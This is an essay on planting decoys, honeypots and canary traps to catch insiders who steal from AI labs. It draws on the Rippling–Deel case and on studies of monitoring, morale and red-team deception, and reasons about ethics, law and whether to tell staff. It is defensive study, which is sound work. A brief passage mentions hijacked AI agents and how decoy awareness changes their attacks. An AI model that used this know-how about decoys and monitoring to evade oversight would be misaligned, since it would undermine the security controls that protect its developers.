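Deel denies the spying claims. Claims Journal's *Deel Sues Rippling for Defamation, Escalates Silicon Valley Feud* (2025) reports that Deel, in its own lawsuit, called O'Brien a whistleblower and said the statement was made under "extreme duress". CTech's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations* reports that Deel acknowledged one payment of about $6,000 in a later filing. Deel said the payment was for living expenses while O'Brien prepared to leave Rippling, and that there was no agreement to obtain confidential information. It also argued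 that a cooperation agreement with Rippling gave O'Brien a financial incentive to support the company's story.

In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer said that Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims could go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations would support the claims if true. On September 25 Breyer rejected Deel's attempt to block O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to arbitration, as Stan reported in *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether Deel ran a spy.

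The payment is probably the most useful evidence for an outsider, because both companies agree it happened. They disagree about what it was for, and a decoy cannot settle that.

### A proportionate response

Pfleeger and Stolfo point out that an employee who picks the wrong menu entry and a former employee seeking revenge call for different responses. When an alert arrives, an organization doesn't know which it is dealing with, so it makes sense to start with checks that do little harm to an innocent person.

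Suppose an alert shows that a researcher's account copied a decoy checkpoint at 2:14 a.m. The security team should first rule out software. A backup, a scheduled job, or an AI assistant that the researcher left running overnight may have made the copy. Speed is one clue. Maloof and Stephens grouped together runs of more than 20 events that arrived faster than two per second, because one simple command or an automatic process had usually produced them. Ruling out software can take longer than expected. Caputo and colleagues had to filter out many machine-generated events by hand.

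The team should then check the account. It can look at which device made the connection, where that device was and whether the researcher was logged in somewhere else. If the account seems to be stolen, the team should lock it at once and treat the researcher as a victim. Locking an account or stopping an outgoing transfer is reasonable even before anyone knows what happened, because the organization can undo either action later.

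If the researcher seems to have made the copy, the next step is to look for independent evidence. As with repeated touches, evidence that curiosity would also produce adds little. A checkpoint sent to a personal account would greatly strengthen the suspicion, while a written request for an old model to use as a baseline would suggest an innocent purpose. MITRE's 2003–2004 workshop combined many kinds of record for this reason. The search should stay close to the event, since anyone's last three years of messages will contain something that looks odd to an investigator who already suspects them.

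The team should save the relevant logs before it speaks to the researcher, who may try to destroy evidence if the suspicion is correct. O'Brien admitted that he reset a phone when he was served with a court order to hand it over, and that he later destroyed it with an axe.

Then the investigator should ask the researcher a neutral question, such as "What were you working on Tuesday night?" An honest person can usually answer this in a sentence, and the answer is often easy to check. An accusatory question, such as "Why did you copy a restricted model?", may frighten an honest person into a bad explanation. It also reveals which file was the decoy, which the investigator can avoid by asking about several files, most of them real.

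Questioning an employee warns a guilty one, so an organization that already has strong independent evidence may have good reason to delay the questioning, but it should not skip it. When Rippling asked to add Deel and three people connected with Deel to the Irish case, the judge agreed after hearing only Rippling's side, but said that those added must have a chance to "meet those allegations in full". An employee facing dismissal over a log entry has at least as good a claim to be heard.

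Only then should the organization decide, preferably through someone who did not plant the decoy, since the person who planted it may be too eager to believe that it worked. Usually the right decision will be to close the matter, move a badly placed decoy or correct a permission. Someone who took a risky shortcut may need training. Discipline should require evidence of harm or intent beyond the alert. When the organization clears someone, it should record the explanation next to the alert, or a second innocent alert a year later will look like part of a pattern.

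### Whether bait creates the act

Some people object that decoys are unfair because the bait can cause the act it records. For example, an engineer who would never have looked for a password might find one in a configuration file, labeled as the key to the company's most exciting project, and try it. The organization would then have spent its effort producing a culprit even though nobody had stolen anything real.

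The usual reply is that offering an opportunity, as a decoy file does, differs from urging someone to take it. An undercover investigator who pleaded with a reluctant engineer to sell a training recipe, promised money and came back the next day with a better offer might well corrupt someone who would otherwise have stayed honest. The objection is weaker when the person has already taken the first step. In a case that TaoSecurity describes, someone wrote to Pepsi offering to sell Coca-Cola's trade secrets, Pepsi told Coca-Cola, and the FBI set up a sting.

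Rippling's decoy is also fairly easy to defend on this point. The letter went to Deel's side and asked nothing of O'Brien, so any urging came from elsewhere. O'Brien's sworn statement attributes it to Deel's chief executive. In a passage that CTech quotes, O'Brien recalled running the search "immediately" and getting a message from the chief executive within minutes. Deel disputes O'Brien's account of the relationship.

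But the distinction between offering and urging does not fully answer the objection, because some opportunities can tempt almost anyone. In the loan experiment, nearly every student took the bait. If a decoy is that attractive, the organization learns almost nothing about a person who takes it.

A fairer test is whether the employee would probably have done the same with something real. If genuine passwords turn up in the company's configuration files from time to time, a fake one adds no new kind of temptation, and trying it is fair evidence that the engineer would try a real one. But if the company never leaves salary files where staff can open them, a decoy called "everyone's salaries" will attract many people who would never steal a model. Bowen and colleagues wanted decoys to be as enticing as real targets, and fairness is a reason to make them no more enticing than that.

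An organization can avoid much of the dispute over researchers with broad access by punishing only acts that would be wrong with real material. Those researchers are usually allowed to read a colleague's design document, so reading a fake one cannot be an offense, however tempting its title.

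## What do decoys do to trust and morale?

People who read a decoy may trust their organization less afterward, even if it never punishes anyone for reading one. For example, a researcher might learn that a colleague's design document was bait and that the security team spent a morning finding out why the researcher had opened it. The researcher may see this as a sensible precaution or as a sign that the company suspects them.

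No published study appears to have examined how employees react to decoys planted by their own employer. Experiments on decoys recorded who touched them, and sometimes whether a warning changed anyone's behavior, but do not appear to have measured trust. *The Doctrine of Cyber Effect* (Zhu, 2023) argues on ethical grounds, rather than from a study of staff, that decoys can erode trust and morale, partly because innocent employees may open one out of curiosity and then be treated as malicious. *Exploring the ethics of cyber deception technologies for defensive cyber deception* (Reid, Okeke-Ramos and Serafin) describes research on the subject as limited and mostly concerned with the law.

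The best available evidence therefore comes from similar practices, in which employers monitor, deceive or test their staff in other ways.

### Evidence from similar practices: electronic monitoring

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 63 studies of electronic monitoring at work. It expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship between monitoring and the outcome, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

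| Outcome | Samples | People (approximate) | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behavior means deliberately breaking the organization's norms, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague.

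The average effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would put about 54% of the monitored employees above the overall median for stress, compared with 46% of the others. But workplaces probably differ a lot. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with stress varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, so most studies should fall within

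0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or about −0.24 to 0.46

At one end of that range monitored staff are somewhat less stressed than others, and at the other end they are much more so.

Monitoring had no relationship with stress in laboratory studies, but the correlation was 0.16 in real workplaces. Decoy experiments with students may likewise miss any stress that decoys cause employees.

Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback, compared with −0.02 where it did not. Decoys give no feedback on anyone's work and record nothing about employees who never touch one, so the averages may overstate how much decoys affect most staff. The averages are a poor guide to the effect on the few who trigger a decoy, because being questioned about a possible theft is much more upsetting than having one's typing speed recorded. Siegel and colleagues did not analyze trust, which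 fewer studies had measured.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that organizations can expect better attitudes from workers if they monitor more openly and less invasively. The 2022 version, which combined 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found higher stress whatever form the monitoring took. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent analyses would be.

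Decoys are less invasive than most monitoring, but they are also less open, because they work by hiding something. Interviews with 22 employees in *My Privacy for their Security* (2022) suggest how technical staff may react when they find something hidden. Three discovered on their own that their employer's security software had added certificates to their computers, and they were alarmed that nobody had told them. One of them found out while trying to fetch data from a Linux console, and an engineer could easily come across a decoy the same way. Ten of the 22 distrusted their employer, believing it was withholding information, while five said they trusted it. Even those ten understood why the company needed to collect data.

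### Whether monitoring increases misconduct

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports that monitoring increases misconduct. The researchers first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were substantially more likely to ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could simply mean that employers monitor more where staff misbehave.

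Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would be under electronic surveillance while they worked, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of it was responsible for their behavior. The researchers also varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much these effects would matter in a company.

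*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, found that about 10% of participants stole something whether or not anyone monitored them. Monitoring improved the quality of their work only when the incentives were harsh, and it made them substantially less punctual whatever the incentives. The researchers explain this as retaliation for being distrusted.

Researchers who feel distrusted could retaliate in ways as easy as arriving late, such as writing shorter notes or not answering another team's questions, and managers would struggle to trace this back to a decoy. Decoys are less likely to turn honest researchers into thieves. But if Thiel and colleagues are right about responsibility, staff might come to see preventing theft as the security team's job and become less likely to report a recorder behind a television.

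### Evidence from similar practices: simulated phishing

In a simulated phishing campaign, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and records who clicks. This is more like a decoy than monitoring is, because the employer deceives its staff.

The review *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) describes a 2014 study by Caputo and others, in which most employees were shocked, surprised or even angry with themselves when they learned they had fallen for a test. The review warns that reprimanding such people could alienate them and damage their trust in the employer, since some will be angry at the deception. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) adds that people may feel judged or ashamed, and that some may dislike the tests enough to fail them on purpose. Researchers could similarly sabotage decoys by opening every suspicious file they find.

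Two phishing tests caused public anger because of their bait. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff a promise of a $650 holiday bonus, then told the about 500 people who responded that they had failed a phishing test and needed more training. GoDaddy later apologized. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent out a fake warning about an Ebola case on campus. It also apologized, and acknowledged that the message had caused unnecessary panic and could undermine trust in public health announcements.

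These incidents became news because they went badly, so they don't show how often phishing tests cause resentment. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a more ordinary campaign, in which a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. The staff knew such exercises might happen. The company had planned another email impersonating its chief executive, but canceled it because it caused internal confusion.

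The choice of bait probably matters for decoys too. Fake files about layoffs, pay or colleagues' health could hurt the people who open them, while a fake password for a storage server is unlikely to upset anyone. Deception can also make people distrust real information from the same source. After the Ebola email, a student might doubt a genuine health warning, and an engineer who has been fooled by a decoy might doubt a genuine design document.

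The benefits of simulated phishing are also uncertain. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* cites earlier work in which training people at the moment they clicked had little effect, possibly because some mistook the training page for a security system that was protecting them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) explains why a company can easily misread its own data. People who click get the training, and some of them were already more likely to click than their colleagues. If they click again, the training may have failed, or it may have helped people who would otherwise have clicked even more.

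A security team would have trouble measuring whether decoys had taught staff better habits. If employees touch fewer decoys after a year, they may have learned to respect access rules, but they may also have learned to recognize the decoys or stopped reading other teams' files.

Decoys could upset fewer employees than phishing tests do, but upset them more. A phishing test goes to every employee on the mailing list, whereas most staff may never come across a decoy. Clicking a bad link suggests carelessness, but an employee who touches a decoy may face questions about theft.

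### Evidence from similar practices: police integrity tests

Some police forces test their officers' honesty by staging an opportunity for misconduct. An undercover investigator might hand in a wallet full of cash and check whether the officer records all of it. Targeted tests are for officers already under suspicion, while random tests can be given to any officer.

The Australian criminologists Tim Prenzler and Carol Ronken reviewed police integrity testing in 2001. Supporters considered the tests essential where officers cover for one another. Opponents called them unfair, compared them to entrapment and expected them to create distrust and damage morale. Prenzler and Ronken found a good case for targeted tests but were much more doubtful about random ones. When Prenzler later asked senior police managers, they also supported targeted tests more strongly than random ones. These are opinions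 about morale, not measurements of it, and senior managers may not share the views of the officers they test.

An argument by the philosopher Morgan Luck helps explain the preference. In *Entrapment behind the firewall*, Luck (2019) imagines someone who has no reason to suspect their partner of cheating but creates a fake dating profile of the partner's perfect match to see what happens. Many people would object to this even if the partner passed the test. Luck argues that an organization has more moral reason to run a sting when it already has evidence that the target is inclined to do wrong.

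By that standard, the empty channel that Rippling mentioned in its letter to Deel is easier to defend than a decoy on a drive that everyone uses. But a decoy on a shared drive is milder than a random integrity test, because the officer has to do something with the wallet, while a researcher can go years without opening the file. Employees may also object less to a decoy aimed at no one in particular than to one their manager chose for them. A targeted decoy could cause lasting resentment if the suspicion proved wrong and the person found out.

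Police forces may want officers to treat every wallet as a possible test, because officers should hand in the cash anyway. A research organization has more to lose if its staff treat every unfamiliar file the same way.

### Exploration and shared documents

Researchers who fear decoys can protect themselves by keeping to their own team's directories and asking for summaries of other groups' results instead of looking at them. The organization would probably not notice the lost ideas, because nobody can list what people would have thought of if they had kept browsing. The review *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024) says that intrusive monitoring may reduce creativity as well as morale, but there is no estimate of this effect for decoys.

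Fear can also spread well beyond the people who touch a decoy. In the earlier example of an organization with 1,000 staff, an alert on opening a decoy flagged about 30 honest people a year. If the security team questioned all of them and each told five different colleagues, 180 people would have heard of an inquiry within a year. If the alert went off only when someone used the decoy or copied it out, it would flag about one honest person, and perhaps six people would know. Waiting for these later actions therefore helps preserve trust as well as saving the security team time.

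Staff may also begin to doubt the documents they share. Suppose 1% of the files on a research drive are decoys, and an engineer relies on 20 files chosen without regard to which are real. The chance that at least one is fake is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A careful engineer would have to check all 20. The actual risk should be lower if the decoys are away from active projects, but the engineer doesn't know where they are. Once people know the company plants false documents, they may also blame a decoy for an honest mistake. A researcher who cannot reproduce a colleague's result might wonder whether the numbers are bait, when the real cause is a bug the two could have found together.

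Zhu suggests that decoy designers borrow a test from the philosopher John Rawls and plan as if they did not know who they would be, and might turn out to be an innocent user who triggers a decoy. A security team that did this would probably put fewer decoys on busy research drives, and would think about its first message to a flagged employee before planting any decoys.

Reid and colleagues discuss a proposal to encrypt the data collected about legitimate users who come across a decoy, and to delete it as soon as the organization has verified those users. This would limit the harm to innocent people, and the organization could still keep a short note of why it cleared the alert.

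### Reporting a safety concern

Canary traps, which use small differences between copies of a document to trace a leak, carry a particular risk at an AI developer because they can identify a whistleblower as easily as a spy. Suppose an employee believes that the company is about to release a dangerous model and sends an internal test report to a regulator. If the regulator quotes the report and the company recognizes details unique to the employee's copy, it can identify the employee.

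The trap can discourage reporting even if the company would never use it this way, because an employee deciding whether to report a concern cannot know which documents are marked or what the company would do with a match. Someone unsure whether a concern is serious enough to report may keep quiet.

A canary trap based on false details also gives the regulator false information. If the company had changed the rate of dangerous answers from 4% to 3% in the employee's copy, the regulator would underestimate the danger. The company could also use the wrong figure to question the rest of the report. Organizations should therefore keep false details out of safety tests, incident reports and anything else someone might base a warning on. Hidden markers that leave the content true would not mislead the regulator, but they could still expose the employee.

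In the RAND framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2, two levels below canary traps. An organization that adopted the levels in order would give employees a safe way to report concerns before it began tracing leaks with altered documents. RAND lists this protection among its measures against insider threats, which makes sense because employees who can get a hearing within the company have less reason to leak documents.

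A written policy protecting whistleblowers may not reassure anyone if the managers whom a safety report criticizes can consult the register of altered documents. The organization could let someone independent of those managers decide when the register is consulted, and forbid using it to find the source of a safety report. Someone would still have to judge whether a leak was such a report, since a thief who was caught could claim to be a whistleblower.

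### The case that decoys protect trust

The alternatives to decoys may be worse for trust. ELICIT, for instance, relies on records of employees' everyday network activity. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* describes attempts to infer employees' emotions from their emails, web browsing and social media. A decoy collects nothing about most employees, because they never touch it. If it let an organization avoid reading everyone's messages, most staff would have more privacy.

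Organizations may well use decoys in addition to other monitoring. RAND's level 3 already includes spot checks of employees and software that looks for unusual behavior. Level 4 adds surveillance for insider risk, reviews of publications and a duty to report certain relationships. Decoys protect privacy most clearly when an organization searches a person's detailed records only after an alert.

Theft damages trust too. When a training recipe leaks and nobody knows how, everyone who had access is a suspect, and the company may close directories that honest colleagues use every day. A decoy that exposed the thief early could prevent months of suspicion and restricted access. There is no published comparison of the damage done by theft and by decoys, so an organization has to judge how likely a theft is and how much its decoys would help.

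The value of what the decoys protect should also affect that judgment. Luck argues that a sting is easier to justify when more is morally at stake, and that a business has little reason to run one to catch employees who use too much toilet paper. Catching someone stealing a dangerous model would be a much better reason. An AI developer that plants decoys to protect its model weights could lose that justification if it used the same alerts to find out who was reading about a reorganization.

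### Positive incentives

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has proposed that organizations give employees more reason to be loyal as well as monitoring them. In 2016, Andrew Moore and colleagues at the institute examined three conditions that might reduce insider misconduct: employees' engagement with their jobs, good connections with coworkers, and a belief that the organization supports them. They concluded that this support was particularly important because it was associated with less misconduct in their exploratory research.

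The causation could partly run the other way, since an employer that has suffered a theft may start treating everyone more harshly. But the idea fits the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, in which fair treatment reduced cheating among people who expected surveillance. Parts of it are also inexpensive for a laboratory to try, such as handling complaints fairly, training managers, and helping employees in financial trouble before somebody else offers them money.

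These measures could also make decoys less damaging. An employee who has generally found the company fair is more likely to see a question about a strange file as routine, while one whose last complaint went unanswered may take it as an accusation.

Positive incentives would be least effective against a spy who joined the company to steal from it. Good management could still help, because colleagues who trust the security team are more likely to report anything that seems wrong.

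## Should staff be told that decoys are in use?

An employer that wants its staff to find it fair has a reason to tell them about its decoys. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because anyone planning a theft will hear the same announcement. There are roughly four policies:

- Secrecy: only the people who run the decoys know that they exist.
- General notice: all staff learn that the organization uses decoys, but not which kinds or where.
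- Disclosure of kinds: staff also learn that the decoys include, say, fake passwords and fake checkpoints, but not where they are.
- Full disclosure to a small group: a few people can consult the whole register, including locations and triggers.

Every organization with decoys needs a small informed group, because somebody has to run them. The harder decision is what to tell everyone else.

### Who needs to know under any policy

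An organization should tell its lawyers about decoys before planting any. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* reproduces the US government's advice, from its catalog of security controls, that some uses may require consulting the organization's general counsel first.

Incident responders need to know what an alert means. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys in September 2026. Zorz (2026) reported in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* that the guidance tells organizations to connect each decoy alert to a clear response procedure. Responders who don't know that a password is fake could spend a night treating it as a real leak. Letting them look up a single suspicious item can prevent this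 without giving them the whole register of decoys.

The personnel department should help decide in advance how to question someone who triggers an alert, but it does not need to know where the decoys are.

Whether to tell the owners of the data about decoys is harder to decide. One of CISA's examples is a fake file called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a monitored shared drive. In a research group, colleagues may open a file with that name just to see how a project is going. The project's leader would foresee this, while a security officer might not. But the leader is also well placed to steal the project's data, and would know to avoid a decoy they had helped to place.

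The security team could tell data owners only about decoys that might damage their work. The person responsible for a table of experiments has to know about any fake row in it, but the team usually doesn't need to tell anyone about a fake password in an old configuration file.

### The Tularosa study

The best evidence on how people behave when they know about decoys comes from professional red teamers, who attack computer networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), by Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, describes a first study that followed one team of three through four tests on a working research network.

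In the first test, the red team didn't know about the decoys. It aimed 83% of its attacks at them, although they made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network. When the attacks failed, the team members blamed their typing or their tools.

Before the second test, the researchers told the team there were decoys. The team became more cautious and chose different targets, but was no better at identifying decoys. For the third test, the researchers removed all the decoys but told the team there were some. The team spent much of its time looking for them, confidently labeled some real machines as decoys, and never realized there were none.

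For the fourth test, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The team still found the decoys harder to identify than it had expected, but it avoided detection because it now knew what triggered an alert. This required slower, older methods.

The general warning therefore helped these attackers little, while the details of the triggers helped them a lot. But the same three people took part in every test, so they may also have learned from one to the next.

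The Tularosa study was a larger follow-up with a comparison group. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analyzed its results from 123 red teamers in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). Each red teamer worked alone for a day on a copy of the same test network of 50 real computers, playing a skilled group of hackers that had already broken in. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoy computers, which looked real when scanned but resisted every attack. The researchers also told some participants in each half, "There may be deception on the network."

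This table shows the averages for each group. The attack participants used most was EternalBlue, a well-known way to break into Windows computers that lack a security update.

| Group | People | EternalBlue alerts on real computers | Successful attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
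| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys clearly slowed the attackers, and those who faced decoys and had also been warned made the least progress. The effect of the warning alone is less certain. It hardly changed the number of EternalBlue alerts, and the drop in reported successes from 8.4 to 4.8 could be chance. The figures in the last column are also rough, because the paper gives 1.4 as the average for the two decoy groups combined, which is lower than either group's own average.

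Attackers who faced both decoys and a warning were also less likely to try to use a stolen administrator account. Ferguson-Walter reports that 25% of them tried, compared with 53% of those who faced neither.

Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned targeted twice as many decoys as those who had not, and misidentified 45% more machines. They also set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning's vague wording led people to look for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

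The evidence on attackers' confidence is less direct. Participants who faced decoys without a warning produced 3,015 messages about failed EternalBlue attacks, while each of the other groups produced about 1,100. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the first study, in which attackers who didn't suspect decoys doubted themselves and tried again. A warning gives attackers another explanation for failure and makes them doubt the network, including its real machines. Some people became more cautious when they faced decoys, while others became less careful, perhaps out of frustration.

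Research findings conflict on whether a warning helps the defender. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite an earlier survey of the field that reported decoys are significantly more effective when attackers don't know about them.

### Why staff may respond differently

The red teamers had never seen the network before. Few correctly identified a decoy in two days of testing, and none appeared to use what they had learned to avoid other decoys. Employees can use the quick checks described earlier, so the same warning that confused the red teamers could prompt an employee to run a check that correctly identifies a decoy.

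Red teamers also have to scan a network to find out what is on it, and every red teamer who faced decoys triggered a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. An employee who already knows where a file is doesn't have to search for it.

A warning might deter a real employee from attempting a theft at all, but the study could not have detected this effect because its participants' job was to attack the network. They also faced no live defenders and no punishment. The study had no honest users, so it provides no evidence about false alarms or trust.

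The red teamers may be much like researchers in how much they enjoy difficult problems. On average, they scored higher on this than the general population, and AI researchers probably would too. Some researchers may treat a vague announcement about hidden decoys as a puzzle. If 5% of the staff at a laboratory of 1,000 people went looking and each opened one decoy, they would cause about 50 false alarms, more than the 30 or so honest people flagged in a whole year in the earlier example.

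A laboratory can reduce this risk by asking staff not to test suspected decoys and by triggering alerts only when someone uses a decoy. A few staff who look for decoys might still try a password to see what happens.

### Whether awareness deters theft

In 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre reported on trials involving 121 UK organizations and 14 companies that provide deception tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of the organizations preferred not to advertise their use of deception. The Centre also pointed to evidence that attackers become less confident when they know an organization has honeypots.

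The 90% figure shows what organizations prefer, perhaps out of habit or caution, but not whether secrecy works better. It also concerns advertising decoys publicly, and a company could tell its own staff about them without announcing them on its website, although it should expect the news to spread. Anthropic has already told the public that it uses honeypots, so it can no longer keep their existence secret from its staff.

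The Centre's point about confidence concerns attackers in general. An outside hacker who becomes nervous can move on to another company, but an employee who wants a particular model has nowhere else to get it. Nervousness may still stop an undecided employee.

Companies that sell decoys make a similar argument. Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* describes a customer, Cresta, that told a red team about its decoys to see how the team would react. Cresta reported that the team doubled the length of its engagement. The extra time gives defenders more chances to notice an attack, but the attackers may also have used it to work more carefully. Tracebit also reports that AI agents attacking its test accounts were much less effective when told about the decoys. A notice in a staff handbook might therefore also affect a hijacked AI assistant that reads it.

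Research on employees supports deterrence more directly. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (2009), John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. They described cases of someone misusing a computer system and asked participants how likely they would be to do the same. Participants who were more aware of security policies, training programs and computer monitoring expected more certain or more severe punishment, and that expectation was associated with a lower intention to misuse the system.

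The expected severity of punishment had a stronger deterrent effect than its certainty. Decoys mainly increase the chance of getting caught, so telling staff about them may deter theft less than reminding staff that stealing model weights can lead to prosecution.

D'Arcy and colleagues measured intentions, and people may not do what they say they would. Careful employees may also pay more attention to security policies, which would produce the same pattern even if awareness had no effect. The survey covered general monitoring, not decoys. The loan experiment did test decoys, and an advance warning had no visible effect on the students' behavior.

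### Legal limits on hiding decoys

In Europe, an employer that monitors its staff usually has to tell them. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had read an employee's private messages on a work chat account and dismissed him for using it for personal purposes. The company had told staff in a notice that it had a duty to monitor their work. The court still found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not determined whether he knew in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or that the company might read his messages.

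A contract clause saying "we may monitor our systems" is therefore a weak basis for intrusive monitoring. The court's other considerations included how far the monitoring goes, whether the employer has a good reason for it, whether a less intrusive method would work, and what consequences it has for the employee.

The same court allowed some secrecy in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket was losing thousands of euros' worth of stock a month. Its managers installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones facing the checkouts, but told staff only about the visible ones. They dismissed several employees whom the hidden cameras had filmed stealing. The court accepted the secret filming because the managers had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large, and the filming lasted only ten days in an area open to customers. It added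 that a slight suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify hidden cameras.

This reasoning fits a targeted decoy much better than a standing one. A company with good evidence that someone is selling its research could plausibly defend using a secret decoy for two weeks. One that leaves decoys on every shared drive for years has little basis for relying on the supermarket's exception, because it suspects no one in particular. But neither ruling dealt with decoys, and judges might well treat a standing decoy more leniently than a camera because it is much less intrusive.

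The UK's data protection regulator takes a similar position in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers. It says employers should tell workers what monitoring they do and why, and should monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a crime or gross misconduct. It also says they should first assess the risks to workers' privacy, and should limit covert monitoring to a specific investigation.

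Works councils, which represent a company's employees, can also have a say. German law gives them a right of codetermination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. So a company with a German office and a works council should expect to negotiate over decoys that log who touched them. The two sides can agree on the kinds of decoy, the use of the records and the treatment of flagged employees without writing down where the decoys are.

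American rules are looser. A New York law that took effect in May 2022 requires private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to notify new employees in writing and have them acknowledge the notice. Employers can state in general terms that monitoring may happen at any time and by any lawful means. The law does not mention decoys. It may not cover a log of who opened a file on an internal server, but is more likely to cover a beacon that reports over the internet. California, where several leading AI developers are based, requires larger businesses to tell employees what categories of personal information they collect and for what purposes.

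A general notice can plausibly cover most decoys under these rules if it specifies what the organization records. From a notice such as "We log access to files and passwords, including decoys, and use the logs to detect theft," employees can learn what kind of monitoring takes place without knowing which files are fake, just as shoppers can understand a sign about cameras without knowing where the cameras are.

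The notice to staff should probably mention beacons and personal markers explicitly if the organization uses them. A beacon in a document can report the internet address of an employee's home, which the company's server logs might not contain. Personal markers in documents identify everyone who receives a copy, including the great majority who never leak anything.

### Comparing the four policies

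No study has compared these policies among employees, so the following table gives judgments based on the evidence above.

| Policy | Detection | Deterrence | False alarms | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Best against thieves who have never thought of decoys | None until staff hear of a case | No hunting, but staff don't know to be careful | Worst if staff find a decoy by accident |
| General notice | Lower if thieves begin to check files | Some, but of unknown strength | Some staff may go hunting | Better, because a decoy is less of a surprise |
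| Disclosure of kinds | Lower again, since the kind suggests the trigger | Perhaps little more than a general notice | Fewer on fake passwords, perhaps more hunting for fake documents | Better for openness, but fake documents may cause doubt |
| Full disclosure to a small group | None against members of the group | Little effect outside the group | Fewer, because members can recognize and explain alerts | Depends on what everyone else hears |

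Telling staff that decoys are in use, but not where they are, looks like a good compromise. It satisfies much of the legal duty to inform staff, and employees who later run into a decoy will at least have heard that decoys exist. The four tests with the small red team also suggest that knowing what triggers the decoys helps attackers much more than knowing that decoys exist.

The strongest objection to notifying staff is that it alerts the least prepared thieves, such as an engineer who has just resigned and wants to take some work along. Decoys are most likely to catch this kind of person, and the notice may teach them to check the files first or to photograph a document they know is real. A spy working for a foreign government, by contrast, probably expects decoys already, particularly now that CISA has published advice on using them.

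These unprepared thieves may also be the easiest to deter. Whether the notice helps therefore depends on how many of them give up and how many become more careful. Let m be the share of thieves that secret decoys would catch, n the share they would catch after a notice, and d the share of would-be thieves who give up because of it. The share of would-be thieves who steal without detection is 1 − m under secrecy and (1 − d)(1 − n) with a notice. The notice reduces undetected theft if

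d > (m − n)/(1 − n)

If secret decoys would catch half of all thieves and telling staff about them cuts this to 30%, telling staff has to deter at least 29% of would-be thieves to make up for the loss. If it cuts detection to 10%, it has to deter 44%. But if secret decoys would catch only 10% and telling staff halves this, deterring just over 5% is enough.

The objection is therefore most serious where the decoys work well. If a team's members would recognize most decoys anyway, secrecy protects little, and a small deterrent effect could outweigh the loss of secrecy. If a warning changes nothing, as in the loan experiment, the law and the effect on trust are reason enough to give one.

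A laboratory could measure part of the effect of telling staff by announcing its decoys at one site a few months before another and comparing how often staff at each site accessed them. This would show whether the notice leads staff to look for decoys or makes them more careful with passwords. The laboratory would learn little about thieves, because there are too few for a useful comparison and people who decided not to steal would leave no record.

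It makes sense to tell staff that fake passwords are in use. Staff then have a reason not to try any password they find, which also protects the real ones that colleagues leave in old files. A thief would be warned too, but couldn't safely use the passwords they found, because any of them might be fake. Telling staff about fake documents is riskier, because it would make them doubt the real ones.

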